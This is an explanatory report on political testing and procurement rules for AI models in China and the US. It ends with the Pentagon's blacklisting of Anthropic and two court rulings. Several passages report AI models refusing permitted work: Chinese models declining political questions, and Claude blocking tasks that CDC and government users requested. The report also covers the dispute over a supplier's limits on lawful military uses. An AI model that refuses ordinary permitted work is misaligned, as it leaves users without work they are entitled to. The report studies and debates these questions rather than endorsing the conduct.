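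People familiar with the government's thinking told the Wall Street Journal that Beijing did not want to regulate so heavily that China fell behind the United States. So far the tests have not prevented Chinese companies from making strong models, but they have probably made it slower and more expensive for small companies to enter the market. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

### Refusals and slant in Chinese models

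In 2024 a Fudan University laboratory scored chatbots on questions about socialist values. ByteDance's model came first with 66.4 percent. This score is not comparable with the standard's 90 percent because the laboratory deliberately chose hard questions, but it suggests that even the top-scoring company had trouble producing the approved answers at the time.

Yu's comparison from the same year shows how the controls change models' answers. She put political questions to four Chinese models, testing the downloadable version of each and, for three of them, the version approved for users in China. Asked in Chinese whether China has the rule of law, the downloadable version of Baichuan's model answered that politics can interfere with the courts, while the approved version answered that Chinese courts are independent. Her study was small, and some models gave opposite answers when she repeated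 a question.

CEIAS summarises a larger study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, which put 145 political questions to nine models. The Chinese models refused roughly 30 to 60 percent of the questions, and the others refused between 0 and 3 percent.

The tests affect the answers chatbots give as well as the questions they refuse. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests that the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders ran on three Chinese chatbots, in simplified Chinese and from accounts located in New York. The chatbots repeated the government's wording verbatim when asked about the one-party state and its leaders. The China Media Project (2025), a research group that follows Chinese media, found similar template answers in R1-0528, a DeepSeek model released in May 2025. Data from the non-profit SpeechMap showed that R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled version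 DeepSeek had released up to then.

The tests do not account for all of this slant. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a *Nature* study which found that Chinese state media in training data shifts a model's answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus also gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, though neither company was trying to satisfy the CAC. A favourable tone in Chinese is therefore weak evidence of deliberate control. High refusal rates are much better evidence, because models do not learn to refuse questions from newspapers in their training data.

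### Japanese models built on Chinese ones

Companies abroad can download many Chinese models, train them further and sell the result. Ito and Takaguchi found 19 such models in Japan by July 2025. To test whether such models keep the politics of the Chinese originals, they asked 25 models, in Chinese, the 300 most political questions from the simulated Chinese test set. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot answer", and as a reservation if it contained one such as "As an AI language model".

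| Models | Number tested | Refusal or reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 17 | 40.7% |
| Japanese, built on Chinese models | 4 | 11.7% |
| Western (Meta's Llama series) | 4 | 5.8% |

Refusal rates for individual models varied widely around the averages. Two of the Japanese models never refused, one refused in 11 percent of cases, and one in 35.7 percent. One Chinese model also never refused, while one Llama model refused in 21.3 percent of cases.

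Part of the reason is that several questions ask for help with something many companies would want a model to decline, such as spreading false information to cause public panic. The method also misses answers that give the official line. One Japanese model replied that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China and that promoting division violates the Chinese constitution. This is better evidence of inherited politics than most refusals would be, even though the model did not refuse.

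Later work is also mixed. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the political guidance in them. But Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes answers from a DeepSeek model and a model that researchers had derived from it. The original model's answer denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the derived model's answer acknowledged the evidence. Further training can apparently remove much of the slant, but a buyer cannot assume that it has done so in a particular model.

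### US government tests for Chinese official narratives

American officials have been scoring Chinese models too. In July 2025 Reuters revealed a memo about a joint project of the State and Commerce Departments. The departments asked Chinese models standard lists of questions in Chinese and English and graded how closely the answers followed the party line (The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan then directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

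NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The political part used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models.

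CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025. CAISI measured its "CCP alignment score", the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. Kimi scored about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very low in Spanish and Arabic (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). CAISI had expanded its question set, so these scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's from September. Moonshot may have concentrated its political training on Chinese, the language that Chinese regulators care about most, though Chinese state media in the training data could also explain part of the pattern.

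CAISI has a stake in the outcome. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek report as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI's staff also decided which narratives counted as misleading. But other testers reached similar conclusions. SpeechMap also found R1-0528 unusually censored, and Estonia's foreign intelligence service concluded that DeepSeek inserts Chinese propaganda into answers about security (Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026)).

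A low score on these tests shows only that a model does not repeat Beijing's line. All the questions in the DeepSeek evaluation were about China, so a model that repeated Washington's line on taxes or immigration could still get an excellent result. CAISI's scores also have no direct legal effect, whereas the CAC can stop a launch and a company can lose a contract under the US government's "unbiased AI" rules for suppliers.

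## The US government's "unbiased AI" rules for suppliers

Since December 2025, US federal agencies have had to include political neutrality requirements in most contracts for large language models. The policy began with Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. An American supplier can get into trouble if its model takes a political side, whereas a Chinese company can fail its government's tests if its model departs from the official account of politics. But under the American rules, it is mostly the executive branch that decides which answers take a side.

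### The order's two principles

The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) tells agencies to buy only models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the first, truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

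The second is ideological neutrality. Models must be nonpartisan tools that "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order lets suppliers meet this requirement through disclosure, for example by publishing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

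The order names only one dogma, DEI, which Trump called "one of the most pervasive and destructive". He gave three examples. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made such images for people of other races. A third gave the answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Almost anyone would consider the first two clear faults, since one gets history wrong and the other treats the same request differently depending on race.

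The order's definition of DEI goes well beyond such cases. It covers suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. The order does not specify whether explaining a concept counts as incorporating it. If an official asked a model why two groups have different rates of home ownership, for example, a competent answer would mention past lending discrimination as one proposed cause among several.

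The two principles can also conflict. If a user asks whether Trump won the 2020 election, the truthful answer is no, which one party likes much better than the other. A supplier that treats neutrality as giving each party's claims equal weight would violate the truth-seeking principle.

A later president could keep both principles but replace "such as DEI" with a dogma associated with the other party. The answers that pass would then change without any action by Congress. The principles themselves are mostly free of this problem.

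### What suppliers must disclose under M-26-04

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. Its director issued them on December 11, 2025, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum repeats the order's neutrality principle almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI".

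Agencies must request four things from anyone who offers them a language model:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the model's test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as a general inbox

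Most large AI developers already publish these documents for ordinary customers. None of the documents has to include a measurement of political bias, so a supplier could meet the minimum requirements without testing for it.

An agency that wants more assurance can request items from Vought's optional list, which includes system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of the supplier's own bias tests, such as "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". Agencies can also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's regulations. The second question would cover changes made to meet European law as well as those made to pass China's official tests.

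Unlike the Chinese standard-setters, Vought set no pass mark, so agencies must decide for themselves whether the documents show compliance. They should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

The penalty for non-compliance is termination for default. Agencies are to state in the contract that the requirements are material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct an identified violation. Trump's order first gives the supplier a reasonable period to fix the problem, but the supplier pays the costs of decommissioning the model if the agency then terminates the contract. Under the memo, a bad answer alone is therefore not enough for a supplier to lose its contract, although the agency decides what counts as a violation.

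Vought exempted national security systems, including those for intelligence work and for commanding military forces, though he encouraged agencies to apply the principles there where practicable. He also exempted AI that a contractor uses for its own administration. Agencies do not have to apply the rules to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, but they should check them before use. The national security exemption is hard to justify on the order's own reasoning, because an intelligence analyst needs truthful answers at least as much as a benefits office does, although it does keep disputes about ideology away from the most sensitive systems.

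The memo expires in December 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB extends it. The next president takes office more than a year later, so the expiry does not guarantee that a different administration will review the memo. The order has no end date.

### The GSA's draft of March 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use to buy commercial products, so its standard terms affect many suppliers. In March 2026 it proposed a clause for AI, titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Much of the draft was about protecting government data, but several provisions concerned the model's politics and went further than the order.

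Suppliers would have had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed both principles. The draft named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as a dogma, as Trump had, and banned suppliers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments. But GSA left out the order's exception for judgments that users ask for or can see, so a supplier could no longer comply just by being open about its choices.

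Suppliers also had to implement, as far as possible, any AI directive that OMB issued during the contract, so the administration could have changed the political standard after a supplier signed.

The government reserved the right to test the system at any time, using its own benchmarks, for bias, untruthfulness, safety problems, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chose. It did not have to show the supplier its questions or methods, although it could share the results. The government has a good reason to keep questions secret before a test, because a developer that knows them can train its model to answer only those questions well. That reason is much weaker after the test, when a supplier needs to see the disputed answers to correct or contest them. Dorothy Bailey had a similar problem in 1948, when she could not see the reports that a loyalty board used against her.

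The draft also banned refusals based on the "discretionary policies" of the supplier or the model's developer. Developers commonly have their models decline to help with some tasks, such as surveillance or political persuasion. The draft would have overridden those limits with a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", wording close to the "any lawful use" terms at issue between the Pentagon and Anthropic. GSA added that suppliers would not have to retrain the model or alter its weights. A supplier could have removed a separate filter, but it is unclear how it could have prevented the many refusals that come from training.

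The ban on refusals also fits poorly with the demand for neutrality. A model that won't write one-sided publicity about immigration for any administration treats both parties alike, but its refusal could have breached the contract if it came from the developer's policy.

### From the June draft to the October text

Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a second draft on June 17, with comments due by August 3 (GSA, Federal Register notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, by Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, lawyers at Jenner & Block (2026), compares the two drafts. The June draft dropped the refusal ban and the licence for any lawful purpose, and no longer named DEI. GSA would have to reveal its benchmarks if it cited biased AI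 as the reason for acting against a supplier. It would also have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

But the June draft was stricter on neutrality. GSA removed the words "commercial efforts", so suppliers simply had to ensure compliance. The draft also listed ways a developer might introduce ideology, including the choice of training data, later fine-tuning and system prompts.

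Many federal suppliers resell or build on models that other companies developed, and they said they could not make such a promise. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, commented that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir, a software company that gives its customers access to other firms' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. These companies have a commercial interest in lighter obligations, but a reseller does have little control over how another company trains its model.

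GSA issued the final text at the end of September, and it took effect on October 19. The table, based mainly on Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), compares this text with the March draft.

| Subject | March 2026 draft | In force since October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and objectivity | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity |
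| Ideological neutrality | No manipulation in favour of dogmas such as DEI | Removed |
| Partisan judgments by the developer | No intentional encoding | Removed |
| Documents on compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles | On request | On request, but the clause no longer lists the principles |
| Government benchmarks, including for "unsolicited ideological content" | At any time | Kept |
| Tools for running those benchmarks | Supplier must provide them | Supplier must make best efforts to provide them |
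| Refusals based on the supplier's policies | Banned | Ban dropped in the June draft |
| Notice of changes that materially increase bias | Within seven days of identifying them | Kept |
| Suspension of the model | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no stated limit | At most 25% of the affected order |

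The clause now applies only when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data passes through it. If the clause conflicts with a supplier's terms of service, the clause prevails, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. That matters less for refusals than it would have in March, when suppliers' usage policies conflicted with an express ban.

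Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She thought the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually. GSA could not abandon the requirement altogether, because Trump's order still binds agencies.

The final clause requires less of suppliers but gives the government more discretion. Under the March version, a supplier accused of bias could have argued that its model met a written definition of neutrality. GSA has removed that definition but kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government". It has also removed the link between suspension and performance. The June draft's rule on revealing benchmarks would help a supplier contest a result, but neither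 Will nor the technology blogger Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026) mentions it when describing the final text.

A supplier whose model the government suspends is in a somewhat similar position to an employee in Schedule Policy/Career. Proving that the model is good does not help much if the government did not need a reason to suspend it. Suppliers have better protection against termination for default, though, which they can ordinarily challenge before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims.

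GSA adopted the clause as a "deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that it can use immediately and withdraw just as easily. Formal rulemaking is due to follow, with another round of public comment. For now, the standard is based on an executive order, a budget office memo and an agency policy, none of which needed a vote in Congress.

### The Pentagon's templates

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued guidance on October 20, 2026. John Tenaglia, who oversees contracting policy, told the military services and defence agencies that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The guidance is consistent with the exemption for national security systems because the Pentagon also buys AI for ordinary office work.

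Tenaglia attached three templates. The office that needs the AI uses the first to choose which disclosures to require. The second lists the documents bidders must submit, and the third provides wording for the contract. Officials can adapt all three to the purchase and its risks.

The templates are meant to enforce the Unbiased AI Principles by name, which GSA's clause has largely stopped doing. A company that sells the same chatbot to the Pentagon and through GSA may therefore promise neutrality in one contract and only reasonable efforts at accuracy in the other. Flexibility makes sense because ideological neutrality matters less in a tool that summarises cyberattacks than in one that answers questions from the public, but two offices could also set different requirements for identical products.

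### How paired prompts measure neutrality

A paired-prompt test gives a model two requests that differ only in their political side. One might ask for a persuasive essay arguing that voter identification laws protect elections, and the other for one arguing that they suppress votes. A grader compares the answers. If one is a confident page with evidence and the other is a short paragraph full of warnings, the pair counts as uneven. The tester repeats this over many topics and reports the share of pairs the model handled evenly.

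People don't agree on a neutral answer to whether voter identification laws are good, so any key for scoring a model's opinion of them would reflect somebody's politics. With paired prompts, the tester only has to judge whether the model made a similar effort for both sides.

Anthropic used this method in *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published in November 2025. The test had 1,350 pairs of prompts, including requests for essays, stories, analysis and humour, on 150 topics. A Claude model graded the answers for even-handedness, acknowledgement of opposing views, and refusals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of cases, xAI's Grok 4 in 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 percent, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent.

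Anthropic tested its own products against its competitors' and used its own model as the judge, which is a conflict of interest. Two competitors nevertheless scored higher than Claude. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade the same material, and it agreed with the Claude grader 92 percent of the time, while human graders agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. Agreement shows that graders apply the instructions consistently, but they could still share a bias learned from similar training data. The top four scores are so close that their order means little, but Llama 4's is clearly different. All six models now have successors.

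OpenAI took a different approach in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in October 2025. It wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with versions of each ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in their wording. A model scored each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- escalating the user's political language
- stating political opinions as the model's own
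- covering only one side of an issue
- refusing without good reason

OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the models' answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of real ChatGPT answers showed any political bias, but that figure is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics.

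In a 2025 study, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Both Democrats and Republicans perceived this slant, though Republicans thought it was stronger. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, respondents found the answers less slanted.

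The study is good evidence that many users saw a left-wing slant in the models of that time, especially because Democrats saw it too. But people can perceive slant in an accurate answer if the facts favour one party, and the study does not distinguish that perception from real bias.

### What a neutrality score can establish

A paired test can reliably detect unequal treatment of the kind it covers, such as a model writing jokes about Democratic presidents but refusing to write them about Republican ones. An agency can repeat the test after an update to see whether the model has become less even-handed. GSA's clause helps by providing for testing the system as configured for government users, because an added filter or system prompt can change a model's answers considerably.

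A single percentage may not show which side a model favours. Suppose two models each handle 950 of 1,000 pairs evenly. Of the other 50, one model favours each side in 25, while the second favours the left in all 50. Both score 95 percent, but only the second has a consistent political slant. A model could score 100 percent by answering every political request with the same useless sentence, so testers also need to count refusals, as the Chinese standard does with its must-answer questions.

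Choosing the pairs is a political decision. Abortion and tax rates are obvious subjects for a test of balance, but a model should not argue equally well that vaccines do and do not cause autism if the user wants to know which is true. Someone has to decide which questions are settled, and politicians in office may want to reclassify some of them. A tester who treats a settled fact as a controversy will penalise the more truthful model.

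A score also cannot prove intent. Trump's order bans developers from "intentionally" encoding ideology, but a slant may come from the mix of books and websites in the training data without anyone at the company wanting it. A low score is a good reason to ask the company for its training instructions, which are much better evidence of intent.

Most of these tests also use single written answers about American politics. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still give lower marks to grant applications from conservative charities. GSA's clause covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. To test these, an agency would need to vary the politics of the applicant or the file while keeping everything else the same. Even that would test only equal treatment, so a model could pass and still obey an unlawful instruction from an official of either party.

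### A buyer's standard or the incumbents' standard

The rules have a reasonable justification. Civil servants who write for the public are supposed to serve governments of either party, and taxpayers may fairly expect the same of software that drafts official letters. The government is acting as a customer and is not banning any model from the private market. Trump's order said the government should be hesitant to regulate that market and told OMB to leave suppliers room for different approaches. The ratings collected by Westwood and his colleagues, and OpenAI's own results, suggest that concern about a left-wing slant had some basis. Some critics of the rules accept the general aim. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that people do want evaluations for bias, "so it's hard to criticize that".

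McSherry objected that people could interpret the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" very differently. She worried that the government might use it to label certain content ideological and refuse to work with companies whose models produce it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another civil liberties group, thought even the new language about accuracy and objectivity left some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor". He still considered the October text a clear improvement, with less potential for political misuse.

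The changes in wording give the rules' defenders some support. OMB left DEI out of its statement of the principles in December 2025. GSA named DEI again in the March 2026 draft, but dropped it in June and removed the whole neutrality requirement in October. Each version of GSA's clause was less specific about the administration's views than the one before, which would be strange if the administration had mainly wanted suppliers to repeat those views.

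Vague rules can be more useful to incumbents than specific ones if incumbents also control the test. Officials who work for the administration write the benchmarks and decide whether to suspend a model, and the rules do not require independent review of either. An administration could mark an unprompted mention of systemic racism as ideological and an unprompted warning about illegal immigration as factual, and its successor could do the reverse under the same clause. Outsiders could detect this bias by comparing the scores for matching statements from each side, but only if the government published the questions and scoring rules after using them.

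### No reported terminations

As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have publicly terminated a contract or suspended a model for violating the neutrality rules. The government also does not appear to have published results from its own neutrality benchmarks for American models. The political tests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published were about Chinese official narratives.

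This is weak evidence about how the rules will work. GSA's clause had been in force for less than seven weeks, and the Pentagon's templates were equally new. Suppliers may also change their models to avoid a dispute, and a company that did so after a private complaint would have little reason to announce it. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their tests within four months of Trump's order, though both had worked on political bias before it. The administration's most prominent action against an AI supplier, the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, resulted from the company's limits on military use, not from a failed neutrality test.

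## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, including its Claude models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and had publicly defended its refusal. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

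### The "any lawful use" policy

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms of use banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon did not treat these bans as a security risk.

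In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand general policy, instructing officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI services. GSA's March draft for civilian agencies used similar wording.

For three months, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. His main concern about surveillance was that AI enables things that "existing law was not written to address", so a use might be lawful only because Congress had never considered it. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

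Amodei also made his case publicly, in a long essay in January and a New York Times interview in February. On February 24 Hegseth met him, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

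### The federal ban and the designation

Trump announced the ban on social media on the afternoon of February 27. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase out its products. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and promised a "more patriotic service" in its place. GSA and OPM immediately cut off access to Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

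Hegseth also wrote that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have forced an aircraft manufacturer that used Claude to answer customers' emails to give up either Claude or its military contracts. The government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower. It barred Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon directly or as a subcontractor, but contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* says that one of the laws Hegseth used would not even stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, as long as it used the model under a general licence.

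Without waiting for the details, more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no military role.

### Who should decide which lawful uses to allow

Hegseth argued that the elected commander-in-chief should decide how the military fights, and that "unelected tech executives" should have no veto. His argument applies the case for responsiveness to a supplier, since voters cannot remove Amodei.

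According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander would have good reason not to want to phone a supplier during an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

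Amodei agreed that the military makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He defended the limits partly by arguing that Anthropic knew what its models could safely do. Manufacturers often make such claims, often with good reason for customers to listen. He also argued that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values, which is a political judgment. Hegseth's objection to unelected executives is much stronger against that argument than against the one about reliability.

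Anthropic also declined uses that might be lawful, so it was not simply showing fidelity to law. Its position was closer to that of a British official who objects to an instruction on grounds of conscience. Sir Robert Armstrong expected such an official to carry out the instruction or resign. Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon change suppliers was roughly equivalent to resigning. The government's argument is a good reason to accept that offer, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should also lose civilian agencies and private customers.

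### Contract terms, criticism and the model's behaviour

The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new version of Claude before approving it for use, and the government identified no failed test in its court filings. The Pentagon had recorded no supply chain concern about Anthropic before March 2, when Michael wrote a four-page memo to justify the designation. He wrote that the risk had increased when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and again when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

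In 2025, however, the ordinary commercial version of Claude had declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Separately, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Anthropic also trains its models to follow a set of principles, so Claude could refuse a task even if the contract allowed it. The Pentagon could reasonably worry about this, and the obvious response is to test the version of Claude it uses on the tasks it cares about. At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware. If that is true, it is equally true of the models of Anthropic's competitors. The remaining difference was that officials distrusted Anthropic,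 partly because of what it had said in public.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because Hegseth had designated it under two laws, and Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit hear challenges under one of them.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
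| Who might tamper with the system | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Other measures at issue | Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| Early ruling | March 26: measures blocked | April 8: designation left in place |
| Main ruling | August 27: largely for Anthropic | September 25: for the government, 2–1 |

On March 26, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the measures while the case continued. She found that they were probably "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (quoted in AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*). Her order restored the situation that existed before Trump's announcement but did not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

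Anthropic also asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the other designation. The court refused on April 8 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), without deciding whether the designation was lawful. It called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and based its decision on the balance of harms. In its view, Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", while a suspension would have forced the military to keep an unwanted supplier during an active conflict. Claude therefore stayed out of Pentagon work, but civilian agencies were free to use it again.

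### Judge Lin's judgment of August 27

Lin's 59-page judgment made most of her preliminary findings final. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

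The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term silently. Lin disagreed, noting that the restrictions had been in force for two years without causing concern and that nobody had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Trump and Hegseth had then attacked the company's ideology and rhetoric when they announced the measures.

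The government's best evidence is probably Hegseth's ultimatum, in which he threatened the designation if Anthropic refused the military contract term. But that refusal doesn't explain a ban at agencies with no military role, or an order that covered contractors' private business.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. It gave the company no chance to respond before acting, and Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. William Greene faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when the Navy relied on reports he was not allowed to read.

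The choice of assessor was also a problem. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here". It is hard to see why he would have wanted that contract if he believed Anthropic might sabotage military systems.

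Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary and does not cover open disagreement over a contract. She also found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government won on some points, including Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios said it expected the government to appeal.

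### The D.C. Circuit's decision of September 25

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation a month later in its final opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk. He relied on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had blocked tasks that government users requested, and on the dispute about the overseas operation. Both had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

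The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision. On free speech, it held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the D.C. Circuit considered only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. Its explanation is plausible for that exclusion, since customers often stop buying from suppliers that reject their terms. But it fits poorly with Michael's memo, in which he cited the company's conduct in the press as a reason for distrust.

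The difference in wording between the laws also matters, because Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. If a supplier's openly announced restriction can count as manipulation, the law could reach many suppliers with no hostile intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies, which have a commercial interest in a narrow reading. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

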